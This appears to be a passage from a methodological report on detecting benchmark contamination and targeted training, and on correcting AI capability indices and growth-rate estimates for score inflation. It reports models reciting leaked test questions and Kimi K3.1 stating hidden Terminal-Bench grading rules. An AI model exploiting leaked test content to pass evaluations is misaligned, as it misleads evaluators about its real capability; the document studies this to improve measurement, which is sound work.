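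Puerto, Gubri and colleagues later showed in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (November 2024) that detection can work when it pools many documents. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of only 52% for single questions. Averaged over 1,000 independent questions, its signal would be about 2.2 standard errors above the clean average. But pooling also magnifies any other consistent difference, such as topic or date. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) identifies this kind of distribution shift, along with scale, as a cause of failure in audits outside the laboratory.

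Another approach is to train many reference models for comparison. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) extended a strong method of this type to models with up to 1 billion parameters. Few outsiders could afford to do the same for a frontier model.

The best reported result is for whole datasets, where the CoDeC detector (*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, 2025) separates those a model trained on from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%. CoDeC also responds to training on related or synthetic data, so a positive result does not show that the test questions themselves leaked.

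Contamination detectors can be much less accurate on reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half of the questions from six benchmarks and tested ten detectors. Soon after this contamination, several probability-based detectors had an average AUROC of about 73%, and one that uses a reference model had 89%. When the researchers contaminated advanced reasoning models in a final training step, most detectors did little better than chance, even though the benchmark scores were heavily inflated.

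*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detection and found that some assumptions behind these methods fail when tested. An analyst should therefore use detection error rates measured on models and benchmarks like the ones under study. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) proposes audits that account for their power to detect a leak.

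### Recitation and the Anti-Hack score

Evidence of contamination is much stronger when a model writes out test questions it was not given. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, tested four base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions) for this on 20 benchmarks. A question counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer. The researchers ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases.

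HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of it, including a spelling mistake from the original. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base recited 73.8%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1%.

A strict matching rule makes false alarms rare but misses some leaks. HumanEval+ contains the same questions as HumanEval with different reference programs. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the reference program. The second figure is low because the rule requires both to match, not because ERNIE had less exposure to the questions.

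WinoGrande has the opposite problem because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can often write the other. All four models produced 13% to 14% of the test this way, and the researchers say these matches are not evidence of a leak. This is somewhat reassuring, since WinoGrande anchors Ho and colleagues' scale, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark is uncontaminated.

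The researchers also calculated an Anti-Hack score, which marks every recited question wrong and leaves the number of questions unchanged.

| Average over 20 benchmarks | Original | Anti-Hack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

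ERNIE falls from first place to last under the Anti-Hack score. The drop in score can overstate inflation, because the Anti-Hack score also removes credit for questions that the model could have answered without the leak. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 3.7%, a drop of about 96 percentage points. If ERNIE could have solved 80% of the problems without the leak, the leak added only 20 points.

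The drop is therefore an upper limit on how much the detected questions inflated the score, because memory can add at most one correct answer per recited question and adds nothing where the model would have been right anyway. Total inflation could be larger than the drop if the model memorized questions that it didn't recite. The WinoGrande matches account for about half a point of each model's drop, which is roughly a third of the total drop for DeepSeek and Hy3.

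GPQA, a graduate-level science test, allows a better estimate because ERNIE recited only 34.6% of it. ERNIE's original score is 59.2% and its Anti-Hack score is 32.8%, a drop of 26 points, which implies that it answered about 76% of the recited questions correctly and 50% of the rest. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test. If the recited questions are no easier than the others, the leak raised ERNIE's score by about 9 points, or 0.36 logits.

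### Hidden rules in coding tests

Coding agents can also reveal that they have seen a test. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks and grades them with hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a November 2026 report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, who found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from these hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

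A replication found a smaller difference in the same direction. While solving tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning and had it list its instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving vocal ranges, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checked.

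An automatic judge counted these cases, so some may be lucky guesses or errors. The results for Kimi K3 give a rough idea of how often that happens. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the exposure probably came late in training. Neither set of counts measures how many extra tasks the model passed because it knew the rules.

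### Benchmarks with a known ceiling

Benchmark creators can build a warning signal into a test before they publish it. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) changes each question to have several acceptable answers, then picks one at random as the official answer. For example, a math question might ask for the result plus or minus 1, with either sign acceptable. Even a perfect model can only guess which sign was picked, so its expected score is 50%. With L equally likely answers, the maximum expected score is 1/L.

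A score significantly above the ceiling suggests that the model has learned the official answers. Ishida and colleagues check for this with a one-sided binomial test that limits the false alarm rate to 5%. When they trained models on the official answers, scores rose above the ceiling. The test also detected overfitting through repeated submissions when they combined three models using only the overall score as feedback. Each model scored about 40% on a version of GSM8K with a 50% ceiling, and the combined model scored 56.5%.

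This method can miss partial contamination. On 1,319 questions with a 50% ceiling, a model is flagged only if it scores at least about 52.3%. A model that could solve 80% of the original questions without memorization would score 40% on this version. It would need to memorize about a fifth of the official answers to reach the threshold, while a model that could solve 40% would need to memorize about two-fifths. A score below the ceiling is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, especially if the model is less capable. For such cases, Ishida and colleagues propose an optional further check in which a trusted evaluator uses the original answers.

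The random answers also make scores noisier. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of the estimated original accuracy rises from 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points. The method can't help benchmarks that are already public without a ceiling unless someone publishes a modified version.

### From a signal to a probability

To build a prior, the analyst first decides what counts as contamination, such as having at least a tenth of the test in the training data. The analyst then needs the detector's sensitivity (the share of contaminated cases it flags), its specificity (the share of clean cases it leaves unflagged), and the base rate (the share of all cases that are contaminated).

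Suppose a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 30% of model-benchmark pairs are contaminated. Out of 100 pairs, it flags 24 of the 30 contaminated ones and 7 of the 70 clean ones. The probability of contamination is then 24/31, or 77%, for a flagged pair and 6/69, or 9%, for an unflagged pair.

The next table shows how the probabilities depend on the detector. It keeps the base rate at 30% and the specificity at 90%, and assumes that detection scores for leaked and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width. The middle rows use Wang and colleagues' AUROCs for single questions.

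| AUROC | Sensitivity | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 73% | 35% | 60% | 24% |
| 89% | 68% | 74% | 13% |
| 93% | 80% | 77% | 9% |

A detector that performs at chance leaves the probability of contamination at the base rate, whatever its result. The base rate is uncertain, and it strongly affects the probability after a better detector's result. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result gives a 30% probability of contamination if the base rate is 5%, and 95% if the base rate is 70%. A careful analysis would give the base rate, sensitivity and specificity their own priors instead of fixing them.

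Several detectors are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If two independent detectors with these error rates both flag a pair, the probability rises from 77% to 96%. If both respond to the same sign of memorization and always agree, it stays at 77%.

### From a probability to a prior on inflation

A probability of contamination doesn't specify how much contamination raised a score. Song and colleagues define Δ as the observed score minus the score without contamination. They treat confidence in a score as a decreasing function of Δ's size, but their general formula doesn't specify that function. *DCR* (2025) uses a contamination factor to adjust scores and tests this on nine language models and three benchmarks. The method below, which turns detector results into a prior for a capability index, is a proposal.

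If q_mb is the probability of contamination, a simple prior is

δ_mb ~ q_mb Normal(μ₁, τ₁²) + (1 − q_mb) Normal(0, τ₀²)

The first part describes inflation in contaminated scores, with mean μ₁ and spread τ₁. The second describes inflation in clean scores, which stays close to zero, with spread τ₀. If, for example, μ₁ is 0.5 logits, τ₁ is 0.3 and τ₀ is 0.1, expected inflation is 0.39 logits for a flagged pair and 0.04 for an unflagged one.

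The analyst can estimate μ₁ and τ₁ from pairs that have both a detector result and a calibrated replica gap, such as those from GSM1k, but can easily discount for false positives twice. If 77% of flagged pairs are contaminated and contaminated pairs have 0.5 logits of inflation, the average replica gap among flagged pairs will be 0.39. An analyst who used 0.39 as μ₁ and multiplied it by 77% again would expect an average gap of only 0.30.

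A regression avoids this mistake by skipping the yes-or-no step:

δ_mb = α + β s_mb + error

Here s_mb is the strength of the signal, such as the share of questions that the model recited. The prior treats the signal as a noisy predictor of inflation, not as a measurement of it. ERNIE's results show why this is necessary. It recited more than twice as large a share of GSM8K as of GPQA (80% versus 35%), but its inflation on GSM8K is less than 50% higher by rough estimates (0.5 logits versus 0.36).

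Noise in the signal makes the estimated β smaller, just as errors in training cutoffs flatten an exposure curve. This doesn't harm prediction, because a noisier signal should get less weight. The correction fails only if the signal's noise level differs between the new models and those in the regression.

The main obstacle is a lack of calibration data. No published dataset seems to contain both recitation rates and replica gaps for a large set of AI models. Kimi-K3.1-Pro has results of both kinds, but they come from different benchmarks. The hidden rules it recited are from Terminal-Bench, and its gap on altered tasks is from DeepSWE. Experiments with controlled exposure, such as *LeakScale*, could supply some of the missing data if the effects they measure carry over to commercial training.

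### Combining the prior with the scores

The last step is to fit the capability index with a separate prior for each δ_mb. The next table continues the example for an AI model with known capability and 0.3 logits of noise.

| | Expected inflation if flagged | Expected inflation if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the score | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Score exactly on the curve | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Score 0.6 logits above the curve | 0.52 | 0.20 |

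A flag alone doesn't lead to a large correction. If the flagged score is no higher than the model's capability predicts, most of the expected inflation disappears. An unusually high score without a flag still gets a modest correction, because the detector may have missed a leak.

If a detector flags a model on every benchmark in a full index, the scores alone can't confirm the inflation, and the size of the correction depends almost entirely on the calibration data. Suppose a detector flags 20% of the scores of older models and 60% of the scores of models released two years later. With the numbers above, the average inflation expected before seeing the scores rises from 0.11 logits for the older models to 0.25 for the newer ones. If every slope is 1 and the scores leave these averages unchanged, estimated capability growth falls by 0.07 units a year. An error in μ₁ would change this correction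 almost in proportion.

### How such a prior can mislead

An analyst may accidentally use the same evidence twice. In the earlier example of a score 0.6 logits above the curve, where the prior and the noise both had a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated inflation was 0.3 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If the analyst first uses the high score as a contamination signal and then enters it again in the fit, the estimate rises to 0.4 and its standard deviation falls to 0.17, even though there is no new information. Anti-Hack scores and estimated performance gains carry the same risk because they are based on a model's answers to the benchmark. Recitation rates and searches of the training data are safer because analysts can obtain them without using the scores.

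A clean contamination check can be falsely reassuring when the training data contains reworded benchmark questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that no single method covers every type of contamination, and that both text-matching and probability-based detectors are less reliable on paraphrases. If a search finds only 6.5% of semantic duplicates and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability that a question has such a duplicate from 30% to 29%. In that case, the developer's statement that it has decontaminated its data should barely change the prior.

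Recitation tests can also miss contamination. A developer may train its models not to recite long passages, perhaps for copyright reasons, but the models can still benefit from what they have memorized. Wang and colleagues also found that later training can weaken the usual signs of contamination without removing the inflation.

The estimated growth rate is especially sensitive to detectors that become less effective over time. Suppose that 30% of scores are contaminated among both older and newer models, with the same average inflation of 0.15 logits. The detector has 80% sensitivity for the older models but only 10% for the newer ones, which are reasoning models. An analyst who assumes 80% for both will expect 0.15 logits of inflation in the older models' scores but only 0.08 in the newer models' scores. If the groups are two years apart, estimated growth will be about 0.04 units a year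 too high. Separate sensitivities for ordinary and reasoning models would avoid this error, but estimating them requires reasoning models with known contamination.

Test questions can also be in the training data without raising the score, as with Natural Questions in the Llama 3 analysis and the semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic. Wang and colleagues found that training a model on benchmark questions and worked answers added about 9 percentage points on average, but including the questions in a short phase of reinforcement learning, where the model got only rewards for its own answers, made no significant difference. The prior for contaminated scores should therefore include a substantial probability of zero inflation, and the calibration data should include flagged models that show no gap on a replica.

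## Telling contamination from targeted training

A detector can find leaked questions, but an AI model can beat its predicted score without having seen any. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), on training agents to work in a computer terminal, describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 problems from 12 benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. The check looks for exact copies, near copies and tasks with the same meaning. Even if it found none, a model trained on those tasks would still have practiced the kind of work Terminal-Bench measures.

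Some targeted training is harder to recognize. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scores pretraining documents by their estimated similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top tenth of the text. The selected text may contain no test questions, although such a filter would tend to keep a page with a leaked copy.

Outsiders usually can't check whether contamination or targeted training inflated a score. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with test data. Analysts therefore have to infer the cause from the pattern of scores.

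### Three tests for two causes

Contamination raises a model's score on the exact questions that leaked, so the gain should shrink on new ones. Targeted training should help just as much on new questions in the same format, but less on tests of the same skill in other formats. An analyst can look for both patterns by giving each model the original benchmark, a new replica in the same format, and a test of the same skill in a different format.

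The four invented models below all score 73% on the original. The three tests are equally hard, and a model with the same capability as the first three models but no inflation would score 50% on each test.

| | Original | Same-format replica | Different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination only | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Targeted training only | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Half of each | 73% | 62% | 50% |
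| Higher capability, no inflation | 73% | 73% | 73% |

To turn this into an estimate, split inflation into two parts, δ_mb = leak_mb + prep_mb, where "leak" comes from contamination and "prep" from targeted training. If the three tests have the same slope,

logit(original) = a_b(θ_m − D_b) + leak_mb + prep_mb

logit(replica) = a_b(θ_m − D_b) + prep_mb − h_b

logit(different format) = a_b(θ_m − D_b) − k_b

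Here h_b and k_b are how much harder the replica and the different-format test are than the original. Subtracting gives

leak_mb = logit(original) − logit(replica) − h_b

prep_mb = logit(replica) − logit(different format) + h_b − k_b

Suppose a model scores 80%, 70% and 55% on the three tests, h_b is 0.1 and k_b is 0.3. The leak then adds 0.44 logits and the practice adds 0.45. An error in k_b would change the total inflation, while an error in h_b would change only how the total is split between the two causes.

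With 1,000 questions per test and scores near 60%, the estimated effects of contamination and targeted training each have a standard error of about 0.09 logits from the selection of questions. The errors tend to go in opposite directions because a replica score that is high by chance lowers the contamination estimate and raises the targeted training estimate.

The different-format test would be the weakest part of this proposed design. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a language model could recall the same facts in different formats. The model became competent at sentence completion after 70,000 training steps, at multiple choice after 99,000, and at a negated form of multiple choice only after 868,000. A model can therefore answer correctly in one format and fail in another, even if nobody trained it specifically for the first. Using several formats would make the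 result less dependent on any one of them.

The replica also needs the same mix of questions as the original. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed only the mix and found that a typical model's accuracy varied over a range of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean. Near a score of 50%, those ranges equal 0.14 to 0.20 logits, which could be mistaken for the effect of a small leak.

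An unexpectedly high score on the original benchmark is weak evidence by itself. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's remaining scores from five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.9 percentage points. Half of the predictions are off by more than that, so an excess of four points could be ordinary prediction error.

The design would not detect contamination that spreads to new questions, as in the MuSR experiments. The replica would show no gap, and the analyst would attribute the whole gain to targeted training. With lightly altered tasks such as MaxxBench's, the analyst could instead mistake targeted training for contamination, because a model that never saw the test may still do worse if it has practiced the original task too narrowly.

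A fourth test is to ask the original questions in a different format, which takes little work and is useful for both problems. Memorized facts and answers should still help somewhat, but practice with the old format should not.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used that fourth test to compare older and newer base models. Their main method was to give every model the same extra targeted training, because they couldn't find out how much each had already had.

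The practice material was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 problems from two collections of math exercises for GSM8K. Each model went through the material three times. The table shows the average lead of models trained after November 2023 over older ones with the same computing power. The intervals are approximate and are based on the researchers' standard errors.

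| Newer models' lead, percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before the practice | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| After the practice | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 95% interval for the lead after practice | −2.2 to 1.4 | −6.3 to 6.3 |

The MMLU result is fairly precise. On GSM8K, the best estimate is that none of the lead remained, but the data are also compatible with a remaining lead of six points, a third of the original.

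The older models gained far more from the practice than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had plenty. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, giving the practice only to copies of older models. These copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models outscore older ones. A classifier using computing power and score distinguished the practiced older models from the newer ones with about 52% accuracy, barely better than chance.

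None of this yet separates targeted training from contamination, because targeted training can also hide contamination. Once an older model has learned to solve a problem, a newer model gains little from having memorized the answer.

The stronger evidence comes from changing the format. Evaluators normally score ARC and HellaSwag, two other public tests, by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without showing it the options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then listed the four options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does. On the same questions, newer models were now ahead by about as much as on MMLU. Memorized questions would have helped in the usual format too, so the lead must have come mostly from being better at multiple choice. When the researchers removed the lettered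 options from MMLU, the newer models' lead there disappeared.

GSM8K has no lettered options to remove, so this test can't divide its 19 points between contamination and targeted training. Some of those points probably came from contamination, since several model families scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K.

The researchers repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks, and newer models were significantly ahead on all of them before the practice. Two of these, GPQA and MuSR, are especially informative because the creators of the leaderboard that used them considered both unlikely to be contaminated. GPQA's creators restrict access to its questions, and MuSR was then very new. On both, the lead fell to 0.2 points or less after the practice.

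On the other three tests, part of the lead remained. It fell by 40% on BBH, to a statistically insignificant 1.5 points. It fell by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and remained significant on both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice didn't match these tests well enough. For example, most practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. But two-thirds of it remained, so real progress may explain part of the lead.

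### Train-before-test

In a larger study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters on the training sets of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They trained a separate version for each pair of model and benchmark, 1,464 in all.

Kendall's tau measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. After training, the average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before training and 88% after. The two math benchmarks agreed only modestly before training, with a tau of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

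The results also help show how much of a score is benchmark-specific. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This single number accounted for 70% of the variation before the extra training and 86% after it. For the Qwen models alone, it rose from 74% to 93%. The share that one number can't explain fell by more than half in both cases, which suggests that much of what looks like a model's particular strengths and weaknesses comes from unequal preparation for the benchmarks.

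Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model, before any extra training, predicted text written in 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training, with an average tau of 0.78, compared with only 0.51 for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. The agreement for base models is evidence against the possibility that training every model on the same material makes them look alike for trivial reasons.

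Train-before-test would be hard to apply to a capability index because many newer benchmarks have no training set and some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models. The method also measures what the researchers call a model's potential, rather than its performance without that extra training.

The method might change developers' behavior if leaderboards adopted it. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers and looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer can gain by changing only its own strategy. According to its proof, current benchmarks have no such equilibrium, while this kind of evaluation has exactly one under mild conditions, and that equilibrium ranks models by their underlying quality. If developers keep adjusting how they train for current benchmarks, an analyst has little reason to assume that prep_mb stays constant over time.

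### Practice without a training set

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a way to give models practice when there is no training set. The method uses reinforcement learning in two stages. A model first practices on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then practices on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and the method rewards those that agree with the most common answer.

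One round of tests covered Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, and versions of it that various groups had trained further to improve its reasoning. According to the published scores, these versions were on average 27 percentage points better than the original. After all of them had practiced in this way, the difference almost vanished. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave a similar result on MATH-500:

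| Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500 | Published score | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Version trained for reasoning | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Gap in logits | 5.1 | 0.2 |

A capability index that used the published scores would treat these two versions as very different models. Part of the gap may come from differences in test setup, since other researchers produced the published scores. The reasoning version also did slightly worse after the extra practice. A version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept its lead over the Qwen original, so not every gain from later training comes from familiarity alone.

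The method also gives steadier scores than ordinary train-before-test. With ordinary train-before-test, a small Qwen model's score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four training sets Wang and Heckel used. With their method, it varied by less than one point when they changed the single example. The correlation between model rankings on two math tests, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. On GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as a plain test, compared with 32 times for ordinary train-before-test.

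Letting a model practice on the test questions resembles contamination, so the researchers split MATH-500 in half and let models practice on only one half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, which shows that the practice did not cause overfitting but doesn't rule out an earlier leak. If a model memorized the answers in pretraining, its most common response will often be the memorized one, and the method will reward it. The Qwen versions also share their pretraining, so a leak there would raise all of their scores without creating a gap between them.

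The method is also limited by majority voting, which doesn't work well for code because two correct programs can look completely different. This matters for current indices because coding and agent tasks are now important for measuring frontier models.

### The Rosetta Stone gaming test

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of benchmark gaming in their own index. They split benchmarks into those that companies had "optimized for" and the rest, and estimated every model's capability using each group separately. If companies train for particular benchmarks, models should look more capable on the first group.

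The researchers counted a benchmark as optimized-for if at least one of eight companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral) had ever published a score on it. The other group contained mostly newer and harder tests, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks, and the researchers took the ten with the most scores from the other group.

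The two estimates need a common scale, so the same anchor benchmark has to be in both groups. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with each benchmark as the anchor, adding it to the other group as well, and averaged the results. (They give the number of anchors as 20, though nine and ten make 19.)

Models came out 0.12 capability units higher on the benchmarks that were optimized for. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year (two months) of progress, which fits the faster growth of 0.69 units a year they found after April 2024. At their headline rate of 0.55 units a year, the difference is about 2.6 months of progress.

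To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so there was no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the p-values are one-sided and the random gaps are roughly normal, an average p-value of 0.22 means that random splits typically differ by about 0.16 units. The gap would then have had to reach 0.26 units, almost six months of progress, to be significant. If the p-values are two-sided, the threshold would be about 0.19 units, or four months.

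The definition of "optimized for" further weakens the test, because a company can publish a score on a benchmark without having trained for it, or train for one and publish nothing. The optimized-for group includes FrontierMath, whose questions are private, and LiveBench, which was designed to limit contamination. The other group includes GSO-Bench, a test of making software faster, and training for SWE-bench Verified could well improve scores on it. Putting benchmarks in the wrong group makes the groups more alike and the gap between them smaller.

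Even with more benchmarks and better labels, the test could miss inflation that all models share or that rises steadily with capability. Each fit estimates its own difficulties and slopes, and these can absorb such inflation, as in the earlier examples. As long as all the models have taken the anchor, both fits would then give the same capabilities and the test would find no gap.

The test is therefore best at detecting uneven inflation, where some models gain more than others of similar capability. It is much less able to detect inflation that rises smoothly from one generation of models to the next, the kind that distorts the growth rate. Running the test separately on older and newer models would be more informative, but only with an anchor known to be clean.

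### Claudiness

A model can also beat its predicted score because its developer chose to specialize. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captures about half of the variation and looks like general capability, with positive weights on all the benchmarks listed for it. The second separates models that do well on agent tasks but poorly on vision and advanced math.

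| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Workplace tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a graphical interface | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Playing a factory-building game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual physics | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level math | −0.26 |

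The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the name, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The pattern matches Anthropic's public focus on coding agents, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic makes Claude this way on purpose.

An index with one capability number and a positive-only inflation term would count Claude's high scores on agent tests as inflation. But the advantage appears on four agent benchmarks with different tasks, and three of them are on Ho and colleagues' list of benchmarks on which no major company had published a score. A pattern that broad is unlikely to come from leaked questions, and looks like a real skill that carries over across tests.

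Giving each model a second ability would keep specialization out of δ_mb, but the second ability can also absorb inflation that several benchmarks share. The second ability Epoch AI found is not firmly established, since it was barely larger than components found in random data. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made models from the same company look more alike than they are.

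### What to subtract

Nearly everyone agrees that an index should remove the effect of leaked answers, but researchers disagree about whether it should also remove the effect of targeted training. They disagree partly about what "capability" should mean.

Gains from targeted training can be counted as capability because the skill is real. A model that has practiced thousands of terminal tasks can do new ones, and people who need that work done don't care how it learned. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is not malpractice. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers didn't ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare.

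Even so, they want to adjust for it, because unequal preparation makes comparisons misleading. Newer models beat older ones on MMLU, a test of knowledge, without necessarily knowing more. Very few people need a model that is good at picking the letter of the right answer. If an index counts that skill as capability, it will show progress that its users would never notice.

These two examples are easy to judge because one skill is useful outside the test and the other isn't. For skills in between, the judgment depends largely on how AI models improve in general, and Epoch AI describes two extremes. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, and developers can raise scores only by improving that ability. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, because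 customers want models that can do many things, so developers in a contingent world would improve all the abilities at once.

In a contingent world, nearly all progress comes from targeted training, so an index that subtracted its effects would show almost no growth even as AI models took over more and more kinds of work. In a deep world, subtracting them would remove little except familiarity with test formats. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view. The train-before-test results are evidence for the deep view, because one number explains most of the differences between models after equal practice. However, those results come from small models and mostly multiple-choice tests.

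Whether targeted training counts as inflation can affect the growth rate more than contamination does. In the next table, measured growth is 0.55 units a year, of which we assume, for illustration, that 0.05 comes from growing contamination and 0.20 from growing targeted training.

| What counts as capability | Growth per year | Years to gain one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Any gain in scores | 0.55 | 1.8 |
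| Gains that carry over to fresh questions in the same format | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Gains that also carry over to other tests of the skill | 0.30 | 3.3 |

All three rates could be correct because they answer different questions. A company deciding whether to use AI for a task like those in the benchmark needs the second, while someone worried about how models will handle unfamiliar situations needs the third. The third depends on how different the other tests are, since a gain may carry over to a slightly different test but not to a very different one.

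Results from real data can be just as sensitive to this choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much newer models had raised the best score attainable with a given amount of computing power. When all the models were first given the same training for the test task, the improvement since November 2023 was a sixth as large. Someone who counts targeted training as capability would call the other five-sixths real progress, which developers made by choosing better training data.

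Train-before-test also changes the meaning of growth. It scores an old model on what it could have done after modern training, so improvements in that training no longer count as growth. The remaining growth seems to depend heavily on pretraining, and the main component in Zhang and colleagues' results rises with pretraining compute. A growth rate based on potential would therefore understate how fast the models people use are improving.

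The right amount to subtract may also have changed over time. Around 2024, much of the documented targeted training was practice with test formats. Developers now invest heavily in training environments based on work in particular industries, according to Epoch AI, and that practice is more likely to be useful outside the benchmark. Subtracting the same share of targeted training from every year's models could therefore remove too much from the recent ones and make growth look slower than it was.

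## Carrying the uncertainty into intervals on the growth rate

After subtracting benchmark inflation, analysts still need to quantify the uncertainty in the remaining growth rate. This section uses Ho and colleagues' estimate as a test case. They find that frontier capability rises 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, which implies a standard error of about 0.056. The inflation figures below are illustrative unless a source is named.

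### How inflation gets into the slope

Take an AI model with scores on ten benchmarks, all with a slope of 1 and a known difficulty. In a simple fit on logits, its estimated capability is the average of what the ten scores imply. If inflation rises by 0.10 logits a year on six of the benchmarks and stays constant on the other four, average inflation rises by 0.06 a year, and measured growth is too high by the same amount. In general,

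measured growth ≈ g + w·λ

where g is the true growth rate, λ is the yearly rise in inflation on the affected benchmarks, and w is their share of the weight in the fit. On benchmarks with another slope, λ has to be divided by that slope.

The weight depends on more than the share of scores, because the fit by Ho and colleagues gives scores near the ceiling little influence. If slopes are equal, a score's weight is proportional to p²(1 − p)², where p is the expected score. A score expected to be 90% therefore has about an eighth of the weight of one expected to be 50%.

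A change in the weight on the affected benchmarks can add to measured growth even if λ is zero. If these benchmarks have a constant 0.4 logits of inflation and their share of the weight rises from 20% to 50% over three years, average inflation rises from 0.08 to 0.20 logits, which adds 0.04 logits a year to measured growth.

The formula is approximate because inflation can raise a benchmark's estimated slope when the slopes are free. In the earlier example of benchmarks A and B, estimated growth was correct with A as the anchor, as if w were 0, and included all of B's inflation with B as the anchor, as if w were 1.

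For the test case, we set w to 0.6 and λ to 0.10, so inflation adds 0.06 units a year. Both w and λ are guesses, so we give the 0.06 a standard deviation of 0.04.

### Why more scores don't remove the bias

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Four times as many independent scores would halve the standard error, from 0.056 to 0.028. The 0.06 from inflation would stay, because the new scores would contain inflation too. The interval would then become narrower around the wrong number:

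| Amount of data | Standard error | How often the 95% interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.056 | 81% |
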